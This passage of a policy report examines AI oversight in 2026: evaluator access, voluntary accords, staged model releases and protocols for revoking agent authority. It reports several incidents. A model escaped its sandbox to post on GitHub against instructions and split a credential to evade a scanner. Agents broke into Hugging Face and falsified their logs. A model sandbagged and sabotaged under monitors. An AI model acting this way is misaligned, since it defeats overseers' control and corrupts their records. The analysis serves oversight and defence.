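| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Free conversation only with pre-approved employees |
| Publication | No company veto over findings, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | Redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable |
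| Power to halt anything | None announced | None announced |

The other three evaluators at OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and plans a second assessment of its monitoring. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

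Altman had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

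The limits on conversation matter because of what happened in May. An evaluator that month might have found nothing in the official reports but heard about odd traffic from an engineer. Under the current terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. These terms protect the company from rumours, and Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, but an employee with bad news may decide not to talk.

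Financial ties can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. But it will directly pay the consultancy Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two firms already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own funding.

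Access and a right to publish can still change a company's behaviour, because a damaging report may alarm its board, customers or regulators. But publication takes time, and the company decides what to do in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues would turn the evaluator into a supervisor, paid from a fund to which all the companies contribute. An unresolved concern would go to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the end, someone who does not report to the chief executive could forbid any of three things:

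- starting a training run above a set size
- releasing a model above a set level of capability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox

A contract could create this power without a new law. The power would be weakest when the company had the most to lose, because the company could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. The authors accept that lasting oversight needs legislation, but even a legal power may go unused. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but it never used the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

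### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page document. Its title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* lists the four layers of control that each company promised to set up:

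- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The board committee could become an important check, because a board can overrule a chief executive. But the document does not give the outside auditor power to halt a model. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company sets that intention, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as designed.

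The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, might still punish a company that broke a public promise. It also supports letting companies choose their own auditors, which avoids a government licensing system. However, a company that chooses its own auditor can avoid one it expects to be difficult.

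The document doesn't specify who decides whether controls are "robust", what happens to a company that breaks its promises, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. Its promises don't cover developers that didn't sign it.

### Two clocks

All these checks take time, and developers increasingly use AI to build the next model faster. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each company publish how long it took to build each new generation of model, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and how long an independent team with full access took to review it. An independent body would define in advance what counts as a complete review.

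Suppose a company builds a model in four months and the review takes six. If it builds its next model at the same speed, that model will be ready two months before the first review ends. The company would then be basing decisions about the new model on an incomplete understanding of the old one. This backlog of unanswered questions has been called "review debt".

The two numbers are only a warning. The paper does not claim that checking must always be faster than building, or that a long review is a good one. A pause would instead be triggered by a rule, published in advance, about which checks the company must finish before it takes the next step. Companies would have good reason to start timing the building work late or declare a review complete too early, so the paper calls for an outside supervisor to time both.

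The important delay at Hugging Face was between the first signs of trouble and when OpenAI understood them. These clocks would not have measured that interval directly, and Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording it as well.

### Whether competition makes voluntary pauses impossible

Days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree about many details. One Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in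 a crisis.

Developers face financial pressure not to pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. A company with such commitments may have to keep paying for idle computers during a pause. Alaga and Schuett note that developers can plan other work for those computers in advance, which makes a short pause cheaper but does not help a company that has fallen a year behind.

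OpenAI's two pauses show that competition doesn't rule out every voluntary stop. The company halted twice in about two months, without being ordered to and without waiting for its competitors to agree to do the same. But each pause followed a failure in its systems, when continuing could have led to more break-ins and legal trouble. The FTC was reportedly already investigating, and in November California sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Stopping for a few days to repair the safeguards was probably in the company's interest.

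The argument about competition is strongest when a pause would last for months and mainly benefit the public. The 11 days OpenAI took in September are far fewer than the 17 months or more of safety research in Gan's scenario. No frontier developer has stopped for nearly that long while a competitor moved ahead, and Anthropic's February policy suggests that Anthropic would not.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore let the binding stops take effect only once a set number of companies had signed up, as some treaties do. Companies could publish their decision records and clocks before then, because this would not slow them down. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety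 and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments have not signed. It is also unclear how anyone would enforce the commitment, so a company that shut down a profitable model under the Paris call could still lose customers to one that had made no such commitment.

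## The record of staged releases

Developers rarely withhold a model altogether. In 2026, they more often gave their most dangerous models to a few users first and widened access later. Each stage specifies who gets access, what the system may do, how long someone monitors it, and which results move it to the next stage or back to an earlier one.

The benefits agency, for example, could let its agent pay claims under £100 at one office for eight weeks while officers recheck every decision. It could extend the agent to other offices if fewer than 1% of decisions were wrong, and return it to drafting if it repeatedly wrongly refused the same kind of claimant. Without these last two conditions, the results of the stage would not determine what happens next. The stage also has to last long enough for harm to show. If claimants take six weeks to appeal, a four-week stage will record almost none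 of the wrongful refusals.

A stage affects a decision if the developer learns something from it and then changes the system, who can use it, or when it is released. Otherwise it only delays the release, although the delay can still help if others use the time to prepare.

### Internal use as the first stage

A developer's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model. In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's earlier tests had missed.

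In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted on GitHub. In another case, a security scanner detected an access credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran, so the scanner never detected the whole credential.

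OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on that machine. It did no damage only because it timed out, so an outside judge might have rated it more severe. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

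This stage changed later decisions. By September, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a model like its new GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. OpenAI also began to monitor customers' use of Astra with tools much as it monitored its employees' use.

Internal use of a model can still have effects outside the company, though. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission but could not take back the method, because other contestants had already seen it, and several later record attempts cited it. The method was a useful programming trick and did no harm, but stolen data could have got out the same way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published that August, OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

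A release stage also protects people only from what happens within it. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the day it traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. Those agents were in a test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards, as Perez notes. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards then on its public products would have prevented the break-in.

### GPT-2 and its successors

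The best-known early staged release of a language model was GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Researchers used those nine months to study how to detect machine-written text. But two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August. OpenAI never held back a planned release because of something it had found, and it could not have reversed one, since anyone could download the published versions. The stages therefore seem mainly to have delayed the full model's release.

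The restricted models of 2026 run on servers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can narrow access again.

| Restricted system | First outside users | Stated condition for wider access | When others got a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners | Safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse | After about two months, as Fable 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same programme's partners | A new application scheme, with no date | The same day, with safeguards |
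| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber functions | A small group of testers | None announced | At launch, without those functions |
| Gemini 4 Argon without cyber safeguards | Vetted defenders | Safeguards adjusted after feedback | After 13 days, with safeguards |

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations responsible for important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, delayed wider release to give the partners time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

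Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it rated 6,202 suspected flaws as high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75.

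The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures whose details it withheld. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold them, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and the industry normally waits 90 days before doing so. The figure of 75 also excludes flaws that partners fixed in their own products. But there is a real backlog, as serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

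Anthropic learned from this that people could now find flaws faster than they could fix them, and it began to support a foundation that helps maintainers deal with reports. The stage's effect on the decision to release a model of this class to the public is less clear. On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It released Fable 5 eighteen days later. Anthropic had been working on the safeguards for months, so they may have become good enough by then. But its condition that they be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" set no measurable threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards improved or the standard weakened.

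The partners' experience provided very little evidence about whether the public safeguards would hold, because the partners used the model for the same security work that those safeguards would block. The ten thousand flaws they discovered were mainly evidence of what the model could do.

Glasswing also gave some organisations protection that others lacked. The partners included Microsoft, Apple and Google, while a small hospital-software firm might have had equally serious flaws and no access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, provided they met its entry requirements. Some requirements are necessary, because a thief could steal access from a careless partner, but strict security requirements favour organisations that are already well defended.

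### One model with two sets of permissions

With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic restricted access by capability as well as by user. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, a weaker model answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. More than 95% of early sessions involved no such switch. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned a third version for selected biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

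Splitting permissions like this lets most people use a model while a few test its most dangerous functions. It also requires more monitoring. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. If the benefits agency's agent ran on Fable 5, the agency would have to let Anthropic store claimants' bank details for that long.

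Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for finding flaws. They found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of requests. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch them before anyone used them widely.

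Anthropic's launch announcement named no result that would send Fable 5 back. The US government's export directive interrupted the release three days later.

Some steps in the release were unrelated to safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for two weeks, then remove it until the company had enough computing capacity. It had no clear timeline for offering Mythos 5 to additional vetted users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

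### Astra and who sets the test

OpenAI also divided the functions of GPT-6 Astra. In August, it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI tightened its internal controls and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

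On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company had built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, with decoy targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol, and other safeguards have to catch the requests Astra doesn't refuse.

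OpenAI's earlier failures clearly changed how it prepared Astra. The trial of Astra's advanced cyber functions had less influence. A small group of testers would get these functions first, followed by members of Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's programme for defensive security work. But OpenAI released the general version at launch without waiting for the testers' results. It announced the order in which groups would get access, but no test for moving from one group to the next.

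Stricter rules might have delayed the release of Astra, which is harder to monitor than Sol because it is better at controlling the reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was less likely to break safety rules in the first place. That may be right, but a clean record is weaker evidence of good behaviour when a model is better at hiding bad behaviour.

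OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that Astra had passed. Google likewise sets its own danger levels in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Developers know their models best, but they lose money when a model fails a test. The US government considered an outside check in the spring. According to CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a draft order would have set up voluntary government testing for 90 days before public release, with classified evaluations by the National Security Agency. Trump postponed it, partly because he feared it would hurt American companies competing with China. The order he signed in June cut the testing period to 30 days at most.

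### What a clean trial can prove

OpenAI also tested Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that employees had given to Codex, its programming agent. Monitors still flagged serious misbehaviour, but about half as often as they did for Sol. Even if they had flagged none across that many tasks, the result would be weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

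(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After a trial of 50,000 tasks with no failures, the true failure rate could still be anywhere from zero to 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000. At 100 million tasks a day, the higher rate would mean 6,000 failures a day.

The rule sets the length of the benefits agency's pilot. To show that no more than one claim in 10,000 goes badly wrong, the agency needs 30,000 clean decisions. That takes three weeks if the agent decides all 10,000 weekly claims, and 30 weeks if it decides a tenth of them. Officers also have to check every decision.

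The rule gives a reason to expand gradually. If a system completes n tasks without a failure and the next stage is ten times larger, the bound allows about 30 failures in that stage, whatever n is. Going straight from 50,000 tasks to 100 million is a 2,000-fold increase, so the bound allows 6,000 failures. Four steps of at most tenfold would cover the same increase, and the developer could stop after any of them.

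These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. A release to selected partners usually meets neither condition. If 50 partners each run 1,000 tasks, and a fault depends entirely on how an organisation has set up its systems, the developer has run only 50 independent trials, not 50,000. The bound is then about 6% of organisations.

Selected partners also don't include the people a developer is most worried about. Suppose that after general release, one task in 1,000 comes from an attacker and the safeguards fail on 1% of those tasks. At 100 million tasks a day, attackers would succeed 1,000 times a day, and a trial with honest partners would have given no warning. Unnoticed failures weaken the bound further. If monitors catch only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 12 in 100,000.

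Attackers also adapt, but at a failure rate of 6 in 100,000, even one who learns nothing from failed attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 50,000 tries, which a program can make. After one success, the attacker can repeat and share the method, so the failure rate for that kind of request may rise close to 100% until the developer fixes the problem.

Anthropic's bug bounty is better evidence than partner use, because the testers were trying to break the safeguards. But if each of the 1,000 hours counts as one trial, the upper bound is still three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. So 1,000 hours are too few to rule out that 1,000 people, each trying for an hour a day, would find three a day.

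### Argon and the time a stage buys

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave a version without cyber safeguards to its own teams and to trusted defenders in its Fairwind Program. Google vets the organisations, limits access to approved teams and forbids them to share or resell it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google said it was still adjusting the safeguards in response to early testers, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google had not fixed a date for general release. The testers' findings could therefore in principle have decided the date.

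The restricted stage lasted 13 days. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reports that Google's evidence of progress included a 35% rise in the code its teams submitted with the help of agents and a drop of almost a third in the changes they had to undo. These figures suggest that the model is useful, but they don't measure how well the safeguards work. To show that the stage did more than delay the release, Google would have to name the safeguards it changed and the findings that led to those changes.

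Thirteen days is also slightly less than the two weeks that Glasswing maintainers took, on average, to fix a serious flaw. Defenders keep their advantage after the public release only if the public version's safeguards hold.

Google's choice of users raises the same fairness problem as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecoms companies, which is reasonable because many people depend on them. But Google did not publish its selection criteria when it restricted an earlier security model in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Paying customers were next in line for Argon after the Fairwind defenders. Google did promise to open Fairwind to hundreds of new collaborators, according to The News International's *Google’s flagship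 AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here*.

Competition pressures developers to keep stages short. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. A 30-day review takes up most of that gap, and the 90 days in the draft order would have exceeded it.

Competitors also catch up quickly. The Engadget article *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that Argon matched Astra's score on a general index of AI ability. Argon reached paying customers 40 days after OpenAI launched Astra. Hacking ability may spread at a different speed. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical about five months after Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, although the two companies used different tests.

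Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't withdraw access. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released new ones within about three weeks in April. Simon Mattias Koser, a co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, told R&D World in June that small models could not yet find security flaws on their own. Large open-weight models may be able to do so sooner. The 40 days and five months are intervals between closed models, so they only roughly indicate when an open-weight model will match a restricted one at hacking. If that happens before maintainers clear their backlog, attackers will be able to find the remaining flaws too, and Glasswing will mainly have protected the organisations that could repair their own software.

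## Technical designs for delegation that can be withdrawn

A developer can take back a model only while the developer controls the servers that run it. Similarly, the benefits agency can withdraw a permission from its agent only if some system checks that permission before money moves.

The agent's grant lets it pay one benefit until 31 March, with an officer's approval for any payment above £500. Suppose the agency now also lets the agent use helper agents to read claimants' documents.

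### Who holds the grant and what it covers

If an AI agent logs in with a caseworker's account, the agency can't cut it off without locking out the caseworker, and the records won't show which of them sent a payment. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) therefore requires every agent to have its own identity and to act only under a delegation that starts with a person. Claimants' own agents raise the same issue, and the agency also needs a way to recognise these outside agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses an economic model to argue that a platform should have to admit such an agent only under certain conditions, including that the account holder can revoke the agent's access and others can audit its actions.

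The agent can use the payments system without holding its password. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent designs, describes one in which an intermediary keeps the credential and carries out only the operation that the user approved. The agent can't leak the credential or pass it to a helper because it never had it.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define the scope of a grant as a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that meet all its conditions:

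envelope = {actions a : task(a) and evidence(a) and method(a) and authority(a)}

For the benefits agent, an action meets the task condition if it pays the right benefit to the right person, the evidence condition if it relies on current records, the method condition if the agent has followed the required steps, and the authority condition if the payment is within the agent's limit. The agent may act alone inside the envelope. It must ask at the boundary, and outside the envelope it must refer the case to a person or do nothing.

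An agent often can't be certain that an action meets these conditions. In the risk-sensitive version of the envelope, the confidence it needs rises with the severity of the action:

P(all four conditions hold for a) ≥ α(R(a))

R(a) is the severity of action a, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. Suppose the agency requires 95% confidence for payments under £100 and 99% for larger ones. If the agent has 99% confidence in each of the four conditions, and the conditions are independent, its confidence that all four hold is only about 96% (0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96). It may therefore make an £80 payment, but it must ask an officer about a £300 one.

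These thresholds help only if the confidence figures are accurate. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind framework (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), warns that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. The agency would have to compare the agent's stated confidence with how often officers found the agent was right.

Checking each action separately also misses some forbidden combinations. In an example from Armesto and Kolb, an employee may draft a payment instruction and approve payments, but not both in the same workflow. The benefits agent could similarly split a £900 payment into two of £450 to avoid asking for approval. The grant therefore needs limits on totals and sequences, and whatever enforces them must record the agent's past actions.

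### Expiry and helper agents

Ibrahim and Li distinguish several kinds of limited delegation, which an agency can combine:

- Conditional delegation is valid only in certain circumstances, such as when the agent is running on the agency's own network.
- Temporal delegation ends at a set time, such as midnight on 31 March.
- Depth-bounded delegation limits how many times agents can pass the authority on. A limit of zero forbids helpers, and a limit of one allows helpers but not helpers of helpers.
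- Group delegation requires several people to approve, such as two out of three senior officials.

In this design, an agent can use a resource only if a person with permission to use it has delegated to the agent, either directly or through an unbroken chain of valid delegations. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation that the resource belongs to. If the agency removes any of these links, the next check fails, unless another valid chain remains. For example, if both the head of payments and her deputy delegated to the agent, cancelling her delegation leaves his in force.

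Each helper should receive less authority than the agent that uses it. If a claimant uploads a bank statement containing hidden instructions to pay £5,000, a helper that can only read documents cannot make that payment. But the document could still mislead the helper into reporting a false income, and the main agent might then make a wrong payment within its own limit.

### Checking each payment as it goes out

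Short-lived credentials are a simple way to make the agent's authority expire. Suppose each credential lasts 15 minutes and the agent sends 40 payments a minute. If the payments system checks only the expiry time, it will keep accepting a credential until it expires, even after the head of payments revokes the grant. Up to 600 payments, worth £300,000 at £500 each, can follow the revocation. The average is about 300 payments if she revokes the grant at a random moment.

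The agency can avoid this by checking whether the grant is still valid each time a payment goes out, which would hardly slow the agent down. Ibrahim and Li built their permission checks in OpenFGA, an open-source authorisation system, and tested them on synthetic data. The largest test had 1,000 users and about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took about 7 milliseconds, while the benefits agent sends a payment every 1,500 milliseconds. Adding agents to the system roughly doubled the average checking time in the largest tests, because a few checks were much slower than the rest.

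The check has to come at the last point where the agency can still stop the payment. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* illustrates this with a trading agent whose order is approved under version 41 of its authority and then waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads to a lower trading limit, which creates version 42. If the queue treats the order as approved, it will submit the order anyway. A check at execution rejects the order, which then needs approval under version 42.

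### Why cancelling a grant can leave work running

Suppose the head of payments cancels the agent's task at 10 a.m. The agent acknowledges the cancellation, its program closes and the agency revokes its credential. But the agent has already placed 300 payments in the bank's queue, given a helper a separate credential to work through 50 claims overnight, and set a timer to retry failed payments at midnight. All of this work can continue without the original program or credential.

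Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs that an agent has stopped do not prove that it has. Under two industry standards for agents, MCP and A2A, cancelling a task only requests that it stop, and an acknowledgement does not prove that the underlying work has ended. The end of one program does not show that others have stopped. Revoking a credential may not affect other credentials derived from it, or work that another system has already accepted. Zhu and Wang cite *Stop Means Stop*, a study of agent software that found tasks continuing after cancellation or a timeout.

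Cutting off everything the agent ever used could interrupt valid work, because the overnight helper might also work for the housing department under a separate grant of authority. But leaving the helper running could let it finish the cancelled claims as if the housing department had authorised them.

### Proving that a withdrawn grant is finished

Zhu and Wang call their goal "root-scoped quiescence". The root is the original grant, and quiescence means nothing can happen under it any more. Every system that can carry out a protected action, such as a payment, must reject new actions that rely on the original grant. The agency must also be able to account for every relevant action those systems accepted before they began rejecting new ones, and for all unfinished work. Work under other grants can continue.

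Their protocol has six steps:

1. The system that issues grants retires the old one and stops creating or enlarging authority under it. At the same moment, it fixes a list of every system the work could reach and every message still in transit.
2. The protocol identifies all work that currently relies on the old grant. Work that could have used another grant, but did not, is included.
3. Each system that can carry out a protected action installs a "fence", a check that rejects any further action under the old grant.
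4. Each system accounts for its unfinished work and for every message it sent or received. Work may continue only if it moves to another valid grant that is sufficient by itself, with no change to the task and no wider powers.
5. Each system signs a report of what it found.
6. A coordinator combines the reports and issues a certificate only if they are complete and consistent.

The protocol reports "not quiescent" if it has confirmed that some work is still live, and "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. A timeout never counts as success. The message records matter because two systems can both correctly report that they have no work left while a payment instruction is in transit between them.

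Between the first and third steps, the grant has ended but the fences are not yet in place. If the bank takes 30 seconds to install its fence, 20 more payments can go out at the agent's usual rate, plus any already in the queue that the bank processes in that time. The protocol allows these payments but requires a receipt for each one.

Zhu and Wang prove that the certificate is never wrong if nine assumptions hold. Among other things, the list of systems must be complete, every new grant of authority must pass through the issuing system, and each fence must work. They also prove that no protocol can reliably certify a stop if one of the systems offers neither a full account of its work nor a fence. If the agency's bank were such a system, the agency might stop every payment but be unable to prove it.

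To test the protocol, Zhu and Wang wrote 17 cases and specified the correct result for each. They ran the cases on a local ledger, using harmless records in place of payments. In the main comparison, a separate program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway. The ledger accepted the late action in both runs with cancellation alone, and also when the grant had been retired without a fence. It rejected the action in both runs with a fence. It also rejected the action after a restart, and when a program tried to use an outdated copy of the ledger.

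All 17 cases gave the expected result. A separately written checker confirmed every result and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately altered to hide a violation. The tests show that the software follows its design and that the fence is what stops the late action. They can't show how often real agents leave work running, or whether the protocol works with a real bank, because no outside provider took part.

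### Reversing what the agent did

A certificate of quiescence doesn't undo actions taken before the fence, so Zhu and Wang treat compensation as a separate property. The agency can revoke a delegation through systems it can instruct, but recovering a payment depends on the claimant, the bank and the law.

Staff can still use the protocol's receipts to see which late payments the bank accepted and review them. Without such a record, the agency may not know whether a payment went out if the confirmation is lost. Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry may then repeat the action, so the agency could pay the same claimant twice.

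Compensation also requires a separate permission that lets staff correct the agent's decisions. The agent can't recover money once its grant has ended, and the agency would not want a faulty agent to do so. The agency should set up this permission before launch. Staff should wait until the fence is in place before they start, or the agent may create new errors while they fix the old ones.

In Armesto and Kolb's example of an action that is easy to undo, a travel agent may place a temporary hold on a fare but may not buy the ticket, and the grant specifies in advance that the hold is reversed by releasing it. A payment has no equivalent step unless the agency adds one. Other actions can't be undone at all, such as sending a claimant's medical records to the wrong person.

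Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose stricter limits for tasks with irreversible effects, such as deleting a database or sending an external email, than for drafting an email. They also consider criticality, or how serious a failure would be. The agency needs to consider both. It can correct a wrongful refusal in its records, but the claimant may already have lost their home. If the agency considered only whether it could correct its records, it would give the agent too much freedom to refuse claims.

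Tomašev and colleagues also want a steeper "authority gradient" for irreversible tasks. The term comes from aviation, where large differences in rank can discourage junior crew from speaking up. They warn that an agent may similarly fail to challenge a bad instruction, so stricter control could make some errors harder to catch. An agency that tightens control over refusals should therefore also give the agent a way to question instructions.

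### Authority that grows and shrinks with the evidence

*Intelligent AI Delegation* matches permissions to the task. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also considers whether the evidence behind a permission is valid and still applies to current conditions. The benefits agent's accuracy test may have been sound, but it stops applying to some claims when a bank changes the layout of its statements. Although the agent has not changed, its authority over those claims should shrink until someone tests the agent on the new layout.

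This authority can shrink in stages. In the paper's trading example, a market shock might lead to smaller trading limits, then to human approval for every trade, and finally to an agent that only makes recommendations. New evidence can restore the lost authority, up to a ceiling set by the person who granted it.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, make that ceiling the centre of their design, which they call earned authority under a fixed ceiling. The authority in use at any time is:

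active authority = proposed authority ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means the agent gets only what is in both sets. Its authority can shrink at any time, but it can grow only when the agent meets conditions written into the grant. Suppose the agency starts the benefits agent at £50 a claim, with a ceiling of £500. Eight good weeks might raise the limit to £200, but going past £500 would require a new grant from a person, however well the agent had performed.

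The ceiling matters because an agent may help produce the evidence about its own performance. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their activity logs. If the benefits agent could do the same, only the ceiling would limit what it could gain. The agency should therefore set the ceiling at an amount it could afford to get wrong. An outside audit would justify more trust in the lower limits.

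The grant also lists which changes to the agent leave it in force. Changes that may matter include new instructions or memories, new tools, new helpers, a new phase of the task, new sources of influence and weaker controls. If the supplier replaces the underlying model and the grant doesn't allow for that, the monitor suspends the grant, even if the new model has done nothing wrong. Suspending the grant after every small change would interrupt a great deal of harmless work, but checking only the agent's tools would miss the move from drafting payments to sending them.

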